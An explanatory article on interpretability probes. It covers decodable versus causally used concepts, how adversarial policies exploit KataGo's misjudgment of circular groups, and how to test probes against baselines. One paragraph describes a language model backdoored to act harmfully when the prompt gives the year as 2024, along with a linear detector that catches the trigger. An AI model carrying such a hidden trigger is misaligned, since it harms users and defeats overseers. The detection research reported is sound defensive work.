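# Decodable concepts and reliably used concepts in capable AI agents

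## What a probe shows and what it leaves open

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a neural network's input from the network's internal activity. Probes are among the most common tools for studying what a network computes about an input such as a sentence, image or game position. A successful probe shows that information about the property is present, but not that the network acts on it, much less that the network would act correctly in a rare situation or against an opponent looking for mistakes.

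A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them in weighted sums, and passes on a new list. The list that a layer produces for one input is its activation, written h, which may contain several thousand numbers in a large language model. An agent is a system whose outputs are actions, such as moves in a game or commands to a robot. A concept is a property of a situation that one can label true or false, or give a value, such as "this group of stones can be captured" or "this sentence is in the past tense".

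The standard probe is linear. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, b is a single number, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is an estimate of the probability that the concept is true. To train the probe, researchers run labelled inputs through the network, record h for each, and adjust w and b until p lies near 1 for the true cases and near 0 for the false ones. The network itself stays fixed. They then measure accuracy on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

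The probe is linear so that it can do little computing of its own. The pixels of a photograph already contain the answer to whether it shows a cat, and so do the signals leaving the retina, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*. But a simple reader could not extract the answer from these raw signals. A linear probe's success therefore suggests that earlier layers have done the computing needed to make the answer easy to extract. This still needs a check against the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, count a model of the world as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input would give the same values. Other baselines guard against a probe that succeeds by memorising.

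A probe's error also gives a lower bound on how much information an activation carries about a concept. If the concept is true half the time, uncertainty about it is 1 bit. If the probe's average cross-entropy loss on fresh inputs is 0.1 bits, the activation carries at least 0.9 bits about it. A high loss doesn't mean the information is absent, since the probe may be too weak to extract it.

### Three claims

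A concept is *decodable* if a probe predicts it from activations better than suitable baselines. A network *uses* the concept if changing its internal information about the concept changes the output in the way the concept implies. An agent *robustly uses* the concept if it acts correctly on it in rare, unfamiliar and hostile cases as well as ordinary ones.

All three are incomplete without the concept, the layer and the range of inputs they cover. "The engine knows which groups are in danger" includes at most the concept. Another researcher could check the statement "On positions from professional games, a linear probe on layer 20 predicts whether a group can be captured," which doesn't cover positions that professionals never reach.

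### Decodable but unused

A hypothetical delivery robot has an activation of two numbers, h = (x1, x2), in the last layer before its output. x1 is 1 when the battery is low and −1 when it is full. x2 is 1 when the bridge ahead is closed and −1 when it is open. The output score is 4·x1 + 0·x2, and the robot turns back when the score is above zero. A probe for "the bridge is closed" has weights w = (0, 10) and bias b = 0.

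| Battery | Bridge | h | Probe's p | Output score | Score with x2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | closed | (1, 1) | 0.99995 | 4 | 4 |
| low | open | (1, −1) | 0.00005 | 4 | 4 |
| full | closed | (−1, 1) | 0.99995 | −4 | −4 |
| full | open | (−1, −1) | 0.00005 | −4 | −4 |

The probe is right every time. Setting x2 to zero removes the information completely (the probe then gives 0.5 for every input), but the robot behaves exactly as before. Even with x2 intact, the robot drives onto the closed bridge when its battery is full, although its activation marks the bridge as closed.

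A trained network can carry information it does not need, sometimes because it started with that information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes still distinguished past from present with 78–83 percent accuracy (chance is 50 percent), about as well as they did for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since accuracy fell to 60–63 percent in a companion experiment that used random starting vectors.

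Huang and Chang (2025) describe a closer counterpart to the robot in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer to count simple shapes, which it did without error. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and keeps a separate activation for each. In the final layers, a probe on the activation of a single object's patch recovered the total count more than 90 percent of the time, but replacing that activation with one from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from these patches, but the same replacement flipped the answer from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 1. Tests of whether this network uses the count information in its object patches would therefore give opposite results at different depths.

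Language models show the same mismatch. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studies models that handle both text and images. In one of them, Chameleon-7B, a probe on all 4,096 numbers of the activation separated the tasks under study perfectly at every layer, while intervention had its largest effect at layer 5. The probe's accuracy therefore did not indicate which layer to intervene on.

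A single layer can also hold both information the model uses and information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activation into thousands of learned components and removed small sets of them. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the model's true-or-false answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements. Removing equally large sets that mattered mainly to the probe changed the answer on 6 percent, and removing random sets changed it on 1 percent. The probe's weights alone did not show which components also mattered to the output.

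### Used but not robustly used

In a modified version of the robot, x1 is 1 when there is a red sign before the bridge and −1 when there is none. The output score is still 4·x1, and x2 has been removed. If the robot approached a bridge a million times in training, and the presence of a sign matched whether the bridge was closed in 999,000 of them, then the sign is a proxy, a quantity that the network computes instead of the concept and that agrees with the concept in nearly all training cases.

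A probe for "the bridge is closed" reaches 99.9 percent accuracy by reading x1. Changing x1 from −1 to 1 moves the score from −4 to 4 and makes the robot turn back, as it should when the bridge is closed. On the training range, then, the concept appears both decodable and used. But the robot was wrong in all 1,000 cases where the sign didn't match whether the bridge was closed.

Ordinary testing can easily miss this. In 1,000 fresh trials drawn from the same range, the chance of meeting no such case is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. Training does little to correct it either, because replacing the proxy with the real concept could raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The 99.9 percent accuracy also depends on the range of cases. If a flood closes half the bridges in a district before anyone puts up signs, accuracy there drops to about 50 percent. Someone could also deliberately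 send the robot into the river by removing the sign from a closed bridge.

Suppose x2 is restored, so that the activation again marks closed bridges perfectly, but the output reads only the sign. The robot still drives onto the same unmarked bridges as the version without x2. The version without x2 has no information about the closure and would need new training or a new sensor. The restored version has the information but doesn't use it, and changing one weight would fix that. A probe can distinguish the two versions only if researchers test it on bridges where sign and closure disagree, because on ordinary bridges it scores at least 99.9 percent in both. When strong Go engines misjudge circular groups of stones, the lost games likewise don't show whether the engines lack the relevant information or fail to use it.

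### Does representation require use?

Philosophers discuss these distinctions in debates about representation, or what makes an internal state stand for something in the world. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property for some input.

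The test for information is whether a probe succeeds. To test for use, researchers alter the activation so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while leaving information about other properties alone, and see whether the output gets worse. To test for misrepresentation, they correct the activation towards the true value and see whether the output improves. In Harding's example, a language model wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". If the cause is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb, then correcting that representation should make it accept the sentence.

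The robot that reads the battery fails the test of use for "the bridge is closed". It is less clear whether the robot that reads signs passes. At an unmarked closed bridge, correcting x1 to 1 makes it turn back, so x1 seems to have misrepresented the bridge as open. But x1 also represents "there is a red sign", and on that reading it was accurate before the correction. No intervention on x1 can change one of these representations without changing the other. Harding accepts that when properties are this closely correlated, it may be indeterminate which of them the network represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes an older form of this difficulty, Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem": if a horse in bad light sets off the same state as a dog, what makes the state mean "dog", and not "dog, or horse in bad light"? Part of its answer is that the systems that use a state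 help determine its function, but this helps with the robot only if someone specifies what turning back is for.

Since Harding ties all three criteria to a task, the verdict also depends on which inputs the task includes. On a set of bridges where signs and closures are unrelated, x1 carries no information about closure, so the question of whether it represents closure does not arise. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to this dependence, because a map of Toronto should explain a driver's success between any two points in the city and not just on one route. Yetman instead requires that the information enable robust behaviour, which survives small changes in conditions, and drops the criterion of misrepresentation. The behaviour need not be correct. A driver who always holds the map upside down fails robustly, and on Yetman's view still has a map. "Robustly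 used", as defined above, is more demanding, since it requires the right action and includes cases that an opponent has chosen.

An opposing view holds that decodable information is already a representation. In its simplest form, this view is a definition common in machine learning. As Baker and colleagues describe it, any internal state that varies with something represents that thing, whether or not anything downstream depends on it. This definition lets researchers compare how different layers organise information without first settling a philosophical argument, and Baker and colleagues do not rank it below stricter ones. They do list its limitations. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual scene reaches left for an object on the right, yet their visual system carries as much information as before, so a definition based on information alone cannot locate the error. The definition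 also counts heart rate as a representation of excitement.

The other form is a claim about evidence, and it can be false. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, use the name "decoder's dictum" for the claim that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. The argument for the dictum is that a linear classifier resembles what a downstream neuron could do, so the brain can read whatever the classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use any difference between conditions, including differences the brain never uses. Brain-imaging studies have decoded visual motion better from the primary visual cortex than from the area specialised for motion, with accuracies of 86 and 65 percent in one study. The reply is persuasive, and the counting network supports it. Huang and Chang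 could check directly what that network used, and they found the best decoding where patching had no effect.

The choice of definition affects what a reader may infer from the word "represents". If representing something only requires carrying information about it, the robot that reads its battery represents the bridge as closed even while driving onto it. This usage is consistent, but it doesn't help a reader predict where the robot will go. That requires evidence that the robot uses the information, and that it does so across the range of situations it will meet.

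A probe can be useful for detection even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads, because the people monitoring the model act on the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. A simple linear detector on the model's activations ranked a prompt that triggered the harmful behaviour above an ordinary one more than 99 percent of the time.

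## How strong Go engines misjudge circular groups

The strongest Go engines play far better than any human, but they can lose a large ring of stones that a beginner would save. The engine usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture. The concept "this group can be captured" is simple, and a good player can work out from the position whether it applies. Researchers can also inspect the network of KataGo, the strongest open-source engine, to investigate whether the network lacks the concept, has it but doesn't use it, or computes a proxy instead.

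### Liberties, eyes and groups

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. When a player fills a chain's last liberty, the whole chain comes off the board. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) describes these rules and a looser notion, the group, which covers stones that belong together even if some of them do not touch.

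A player may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds completely. A group with two separate eyes is permanently alive, because an opposing stone placed in one eye would have no liberties while the other eye stayed open. A group with fewer than two eyes is usually dead unless it can connect to a living group or capture some of the stones around it. When two groups can each survive only by capturing the other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually wins.

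A cyclic group is a connected set of stones that forms a closed loop around enemy stones. The rules treat it like any other group. Players score a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, so capturing a large cyclic group can decide a game.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with search. As its creator David Wu explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020), the network has two main outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability of being good, and the value output estimates who will win. By playing against itself, KataGo trains the policy output to match the moves that search preferred and the value output to match the results of the games.

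The network's input records whether each point on the board has a stone and whose it is. It also marks stones with exactly one, two or three liberties, which ordinary code counts without error, but gives no exact count above three. Most of the network's layers are 3-by-3 convolutions, which compute each point's new numbers only from the old numbers for that point and its eight neighbours. A few layers use global pooling, which takes averages and maximums over the whole board and adds the result back at every point.

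Search then explores possible continuations, one position at a time. Each position it examines is a visit. At every step it follows the move c with the highest score:

score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move c, P(c) is the policy's probability for c, N(c) is the number of visits to c, and N is the total number of visits to all moves. The second term favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits.

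This makes search depend on the network it is supposed to correct. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 90 percent to one move and 0.1 percent to the only move that saves a group, while the value output puts the chance of winning at 98 percent. KataGo gives an untried move a provisional value somewhat below that of the current position, here about 0.79. With these numbers, search first tries the saving move only after more than 30,000 visits. Even then, if the value output already rates the group as safe, the move looks like a wasted turn until search reads far enough ahead to see the group captured.

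### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked the strongest KataGo network of the time. They trained an adversary, an agent that learns only to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, so they barred the victim from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. Training against this victim produced the attack on circular groups.

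An expert player on the team analysed one of the lost games in detail. The victim played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, as White, opened so poorly that Black's estimated chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board, which by normal standards was dead. Elsewhere White mostly played near the edges and left the centre to Black. Starting at move 74, White used its "dead" stones to help surround a ring of Black's stones in the top left, slowly closing in over the next hundred or so moves. At move 189 Black could still have saved the ring, and won by a huge margin, with a straightforward move that someone who had played for only a few months might find. It played elsewhere and could no longer save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black had no chance of recovering.

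The victim's estimates follow a similar course in most of the adversary's wins. They stay above 99 percent for most of the game and then collapse, often just one move before the capture. More search makes the attack less reliable but does not stop it:

| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,048 |
| Defended | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
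| Undefended | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Undefended | 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| Undefended | 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, their adversary still won 36 of 50 games. That result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. The games are rarely close. In the ten-million-visit games on the project's page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost by 127.5 and 282.5.

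To test whether more search would prevent these mistakes, the expert picked ten positions from games against an older version of the adversary, each the victim's last chance to win. The victim chose a losing move in all ten with its original 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000. The final adversary set deeper traps, and in five positions from games it won against a victim with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

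The adversary is a poor player. A novice on the team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it ranked at about beginner level over more than 2,300 games on a public server. It beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness, which other engines share. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two independently trained engines that even the best humans almost never beat.

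People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat any opponent. The method is to place a group where the engine will surround it, then surround the resulting ring and secure the capture before the engine defends. Other players have since used this method against several more engines. A person can adapt it to many games, so the weakness must cover a class of positions, not just a few memorised sequences.

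The games the adversary lost are harder to interpret. In all ten that the expert examined, it had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but blundered. In the other six, the victim broke through the encirclement. Its moves might have been a response to the danger, but a player with a large lead would normally make the same moves to finish the game, so a correct move does not show that the network had judged the ring correctly.

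### Breaking the ring with a single stone

Wang and colleagues built minimal pairs, two positions that differ in one small respect, because a full game changes too many things at once to show that the ring itself causes the error. One pair comes from a game between a member of the team and KataGo. In the first position, one player has a dead cyclic group. In the second, one stone has the opposite colour, which breaks the ring. This changes the score by at most one point and does not affect any liberty count, the status of any group or the best next moves. Yet many versions of KataGo, without search, evaluate the two positions very differently. The same happens in a simpler position that the team constructed by hand, where swapping the colours of two adjacent stones breaks the ring without changing the score.

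The comparison rules out several other explanations. If the network were only weak at large groups, crowded boards or long fights, it should do about equally badly on both positions in a pair. The comparison also shows that something inside the network depends on whether the ring is closed, because the evaluation changes so much when a single stone opens the ring.

Wang and colleagues then looked for where the two halves differ inside the network. Each layer has 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels stood out, above all the two they label M4 and K15. These differed across the entire board, including points far from the ring, and earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels stood out in three further comparisons:

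- In the hand-made pair, they again differed more than any others.
- In a pair where the ring was alive and in no danger, they differed more faintly.
- On a single cyclic position, they differed between the attacked network and a later version that had trained on such positions.

As a control, the team also changed an irrelevant stone in a position where the loop was already broken. M4 and K15 then showed nothing unusual.

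These channels may reflect the network's mistaken estimate of who is winning rather than detect the ring itself. Their sign depends on whose turn it is to move, as expected of such an estimate. The fainter difference for the living ring fits too, because that ring is safe and the network's error changes little. Global pooling would also spread an estimate of the overall result to every point on the board. Wang and colleagues caution that the channels may not be the root cause, because other differences between the two versions of the network begin in earlier layers.

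They did not intervene on the channels. In their appendix, they only compare activations and suggest layer 26 as a possible place for targeted interventions. An experiment could copy M4 and K15 from the broken ring into a run on the intact one and check whether the evaluation becomes correct. Without such a test, the evidence shows that the channels vary with the loop, but not that they cause the blunder.

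### Counting liberties round a loop

In a convolutional network, each layer can pass information only from a point to its neighbours, so the network must count a large group's liberties step by step over several layers. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Wu suggests that it learns to do this by passing counts along connected stones. If a stone receives a count of three liberties from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes a count of four to its western neighbour. Other counts travel from west to east in the same way. Each stone can then add the counts arriving from every direction to its own liberties.

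On a line of stones, or a shape that branches without closing, this gives the right total. Messages stop at the ends, and no liberty reaches a stone by two routes. On a ring there are no ends. Take 16 stones with five liberties among them, each liberty touching just one stone, and follow the total at a stone that has none of its own:

| Steps of message passing | Total on an open line | Total on a ring |
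|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 10 |
| 32 | 5 | 20 |
| 48 | 5 | 30 |

After 16 steps around the ring, the clockwise messages have counted all five liberties once, and so have the anticlockwise messages. Each further circuit adds ten more to the count. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks with two convolutions in each, enough for several circuits. If the ring can survive only by capturing a white chain with eight liberties, it is behind in the race, five liberties to eight, but the inflated count puts it well ahead.

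Avoiding the error would take a more complicated method that tracks where each count came from. According to Wu, training puts little pressure on the network to learn one. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, and a few layers can recognise them whole. Large rings that are not already safe for other reasons probably occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, so the simple count is right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

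Wu gives a probability of more than 70 percent that this is qualitatively what happens, and the same for the looser claim that local convolutions and scarce data are the main reason, even if the details are wrong. One reader objected that KataGo solves other problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, because KataGo consistently fails when the surrounding group links back to itself but does well when the surrounding group encloses the same kind of group without forming a loop. Wu also reports that KataGo's evaluations of many cyclic positions changed dramatically within two months, after a few tenths of a percent of its training games were started from such positions. This supports the scarce-data part of the hypothesis, but it would also fit almost any other mechanism that persisted because examples were too rare to correct it.

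The exact liberty counts in KataGo's input make it harder to explain its error as a miscount alone. In a sample of the adversary's wins against a victim with less search, an average of 6.4 moves passed between the victim's last chance and the capture. White makes about half of those moves, so the ring often had only three or four liberties left when the victim went wrong. In many cases, then, the correct count was probably in the input, or about to be, when the network still rated the ring as safe.

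A miscount of eyes might explain the mistake. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu puts the hypothesis more plainly: the network follows a group in every direction and counts "eyes and/or liberties" until it reaches an end. A ring with one eye could then appear to have two. Because a group with two eyes is alive even if it has only two liberties, the network could count two liberties correctly and still misjudge the ring as alive.

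Two other observations suggest that the proxy is looser than a count along touching stones. The expert found that KataGo also misjudges some rings with a stone missing, although a count passed only between touching stones would stop at the gap. The network may treat stones as joined when it expects them to connect, as human players do. Also, partway through training, the adversary often beat a victim that played without search by capturing large groups with no loop, in positions crowded with stones that were one move from capture. That earlier attack almost never worked against a victim using 4,096 visits of search. KataGo thus seems to judge large groups only approximately in general, and its error seems to be large and lasting enough to survive search when the groups form closed loops.

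### Engines with a different architecture

If convolutions were the cause, a network without them should be immune. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go engine built on a vision transformer. The transformer's attention mechanism lets every point draw on every other point within a single layer, so information about a ring does not have to travel from stone to stone. The engine learned only from its own games, through KataGo-style self-play training. They estimated that it played at the level of the strongest humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

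Even at 65,536 visits, the vision transformer engine lost 78 percent of its games to an adversary adapted to it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5 percent of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer. In one game described on the project's page *Vision transformer*, the engine completed its ring at move 248 and captured the stones inside it at move 255. The adversary then placed new stones in the empty space. By move 283 the engine could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

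This rules out convolutions as a necessary cause. It is weaker evidence against double counting, because a transformer can process the whole board at once but could still learn to combine information from adjacent stones layer by layer, as a convolutional network does, if that worked in nearly all its games. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. They suspect self-play, since an engine that plays only copies of itself may never have to defend a ring against an opponent that attacks it properly.

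Self-play can't be the whole explanation either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks of similar size on a million games between strong human players. (This Wu is not KataGo's creator.) In games that started from 24 openings already containing a ring, the cyclic adversary won 70 percent against a purely convolutional network and 24 percent against one that mixed convolutions with transformer blocks. Both networks were much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues attacked, so some of the losses may reflect ordinary weakness. But the convolutional network failed often without any self-play, and the large gap between the two suggests that architecture affects the problem's severity. Large, endangered rings are rare in the training games of all these engines. Of the two causes in Wu's looser claim, scarce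 data has more support than convolutions.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, which does not involve rings. It relies on superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo needlessly adds a stone to one that is already in danger. The adversary then captures both. Normally KataGo could take back the capturing stone at once, but here that would restore the position from before the gift, so superko forbids it. This brings a dead group of the adversary's back to life. The attack won 91 percent of games against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, at 512 visits.

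In this case, the network's input includes the missing consideration. KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives both the version of the rule in force and a mark on every move that the rule currently forbids. The mark comes too late to help, because the recapture becomes illegal only after the gift. The version of the rule is available from the first move, but when Wu changed it in these positions, the network's predictions did not change, even though the rule decides who wins.

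The likely reason is again that the exception is rare. Similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, but there the order of moves makes the gift harmless, and the choice of superko rule almost never affects the best move. The network has apparently learned to treat the shape as safe without accounting for the exception. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects this error more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

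Wu's check is a simple intervention on the input rather than on an activation. It shows that the policy and value outputs ignore the rule in these positions, but not whether the network loses information about the rule in the early layers or carries it unused to the last layer. Researchers cannot run an equally clean check for circular groups, because no single input encodes whether a group can be captured, and the network has to work that out from the stones.

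### Absent, unused or replaced by a proxy

The concept "this ring can be captured" may be *absent*, so that no layer's activations distinguish rings that the opponent can capture from rings that are safe. It may instead be *present but unused*, if some layer's activations correctly distinguish them but the policy and value outputs do not depend on that information. Or the outputs may depend on a *proxy* for the concept, such as a count that is wrong when a group forms a loop.

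The evidence suggests that KataGo judges whether a group is safe using a proxy, a substitute calculation that works on other shapes but fails on rings. KataGo confidently rates dead rings as safe, whereas a network with no estimate of a ring's safety would more likely give uncertain ratings or err in both directions. The error also appears when the loop is closed and disappears when it is open, even when this makes no difference to the liberties, the status of the groups or the best move. Double counting is the best available candidate for the substitute calculation, but nobody has located it in the network.

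Tseng and colleagues instead write that the engines "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs learn easily. This is a fair description of how the engines play, since even those trained on many rings continued to lose to new variants. But the evidence does not show that the network contains no representation of cyclic shapes. The experiments measure wins and losses, which are compatible with all three diagnoses, and the minimal pairs show that KataGo's evaluation does respond to whether a ring is closed, though in the wrong way. The network lacks, or fails to use, a correct judgement of whether the opponent can capture the ring.

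As with the delivery robot, a proxy that controls the output does not rule out a correct but unused judgement elsewhere in the network. For KataGo, there is one hint that no such judgement existed. If the right answer had been available just before the outputs, training on cyclic positions could have fixed the problem by adjusting a few late connections. Wang and colleagues found instead that this training changed activations gradually from about layer 11 and markedly from around layers 16 to 22, in a network of about 40 layers. The network may therefore have had to compute something new. But training adjusts every layer at once, so large changes in the middle do not prove that a small change at the end would have failed.

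A probe could help settle the matter, but no published study appears to have trained one to tell capturable rings from safe ones in KataGo or any other strong engine. In the closest test, Ju and colleagues gave their two networks an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from 1 for Black to −1 for White, and applied it to 24 games with rings. The squared error for a stone is at most 4, which occurs when the output is at the wrong extreme. The convolutional network's error averaged 2.58 and exceeded 3.6 in 11 of the games, where its predictions were confidently wrong. The mixed network averaged 1.07, which is much better but still slightly worse than the 1 it would have scored by outputting zero everywhere, favoring neither player.

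This test, like the lost games, shows that the networks judge rings poorly, but it does not show that they lack the information. An output trained on ordinary games may rely on the same proxy as the rest of the network, even if another direction in the activations encodes the right answer. To find such a direction, researchers would have to train a probe on rings of both kinds and test it on new ones.

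Other studies of Go networks have not focused on circular groups. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) uses probes for terms that human commentators use, and *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks down KataGo's value output into the effects of combinations of stones in positions from self-play. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* comes closer to identifying a mechanism. It traces Leela Zero's judgement of ladders, a basic capturing sequence that runs diagonally across the board, to a very small set of components that cause the judgement. It also names the cyclic attack as a promising target for the same kind of work, but leaves open whether a liberty-counting mechanism can be found that explains it.

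KataGo has changed since these experiments. Even after more than a year of training on cyclic positions, its May 2024 network lost 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits to a new cyclic adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained. By August 2026 the project had released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results for cyclic groups. The 2024 transformer engine is a reason not to assume that the new design has fixed KataGo's misjudgment of these groups.

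## Testing whether a concept can be decoded

A probe for capturable rings in KataGo would need the same checks as a probe for any other concept. Researchers label the concept on many inputs and divide these into a training set and a test set with no near-duplicates in common. They then train a probe at each layer and compare its score with several baselines. Finally, they change the inputs and test the probe again without retraining it, and probes with near-perfect scores have often failed this test.

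### Labels and splits

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They treated a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some functions came from the code that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to score features such as mobility and king safety. They wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as forks and pins.

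Labels computed by code are consistent, but they fix one meaning for the concept. When a probe poorly predicts Stockfish's "threats" score, AlphaZero may not compute threats, or it may compute them but assign them different values.

Two positions one move apart in the same game are almost identical and usually share a label. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe can succeed by recognising the game. In Go, every position also has up to eight rotated and reflected versions. The safe method is to put each game, with all its rotations and reflections, entirely in one set. McGrath and colleagues removed exact duplicates but sampled single positions rather than whole games. For numerical concepts they drew 100,000 training positions from 100,000 games, about one per game, so any leak was probably small.

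### A probe at each layer

AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, each producing 16,384 numbers. McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every concept at every layer, and repeated this for versions of the network saved during training. A penalty on the weights pushed most of them to zero. They scored numerical concepts with

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

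which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Accuracy for "the opponent threatens checkmate" rose throughout the network. For the difference in piece counts it peaked early and then fell sharply, so a probe on the last layer alone would have missed much of this information. When researchers report only the best layer, they should choose it on separate validation data, because the best of 20 test scores is partly luck.

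The probe's good average score hid one kind of position where its predictions consistently differed from Stockfish's scores. In all 12 of the most extreme cases where the probe predicted a much better score for White than Stockfish gave, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search plays such exchanges out, so its evaluation code can ignore them, while AlphaZero's network has to account for them.

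These concepts all came from people. A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that do not appear in human games. Four leading grandmasters studied example positions to learn them.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is a probe on the raw input. It identifies concepts that were already easy to extract from the input, such as the number of pieces each chess player has left.

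A second baseline is a probe on an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. Random layers combine the input in many ways, and some of these combinations happen to make a concept easier to extract. If the probe does equally well on the trained network and the untrained one, its success isn't evidence that the network learned anything about the concept.

Neither baseline shows how much of a probe's score comes from memorising. For this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control task. They studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model whose activation for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. For the control task they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these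 tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity measures the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the concept − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer identified the part of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy and the random tag with 71.2 percent. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on parts of speech but 21.6 points more accurate on random tags, so its high part-of-speech accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech.

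Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The untrained network in this table received ELMo's trained word vectors, but its own layers had random weights:

| Source of activations | Linear probe's accuracy | Accuracy on control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

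A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network. But random tags are much harder to learn from ELMo's layer, which suggests that its probe depends less on recognising individual words and more on something ELMo computed from context.

A control task needs units that appear in both the training and test sets, as words do. McGrath and colleagues instead gave each chess position its own random number. No probe can predict the random numbers given to new positions, so this control can expose a leak between the sets but cannot measure how much the probe memorises. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, still measure decodability by selectivity and adapt the unit to the concept. For a concept about pairs of consecutive words, they give each pair a random label. In Go, the unit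 could be the arrangement of stones in a small area.

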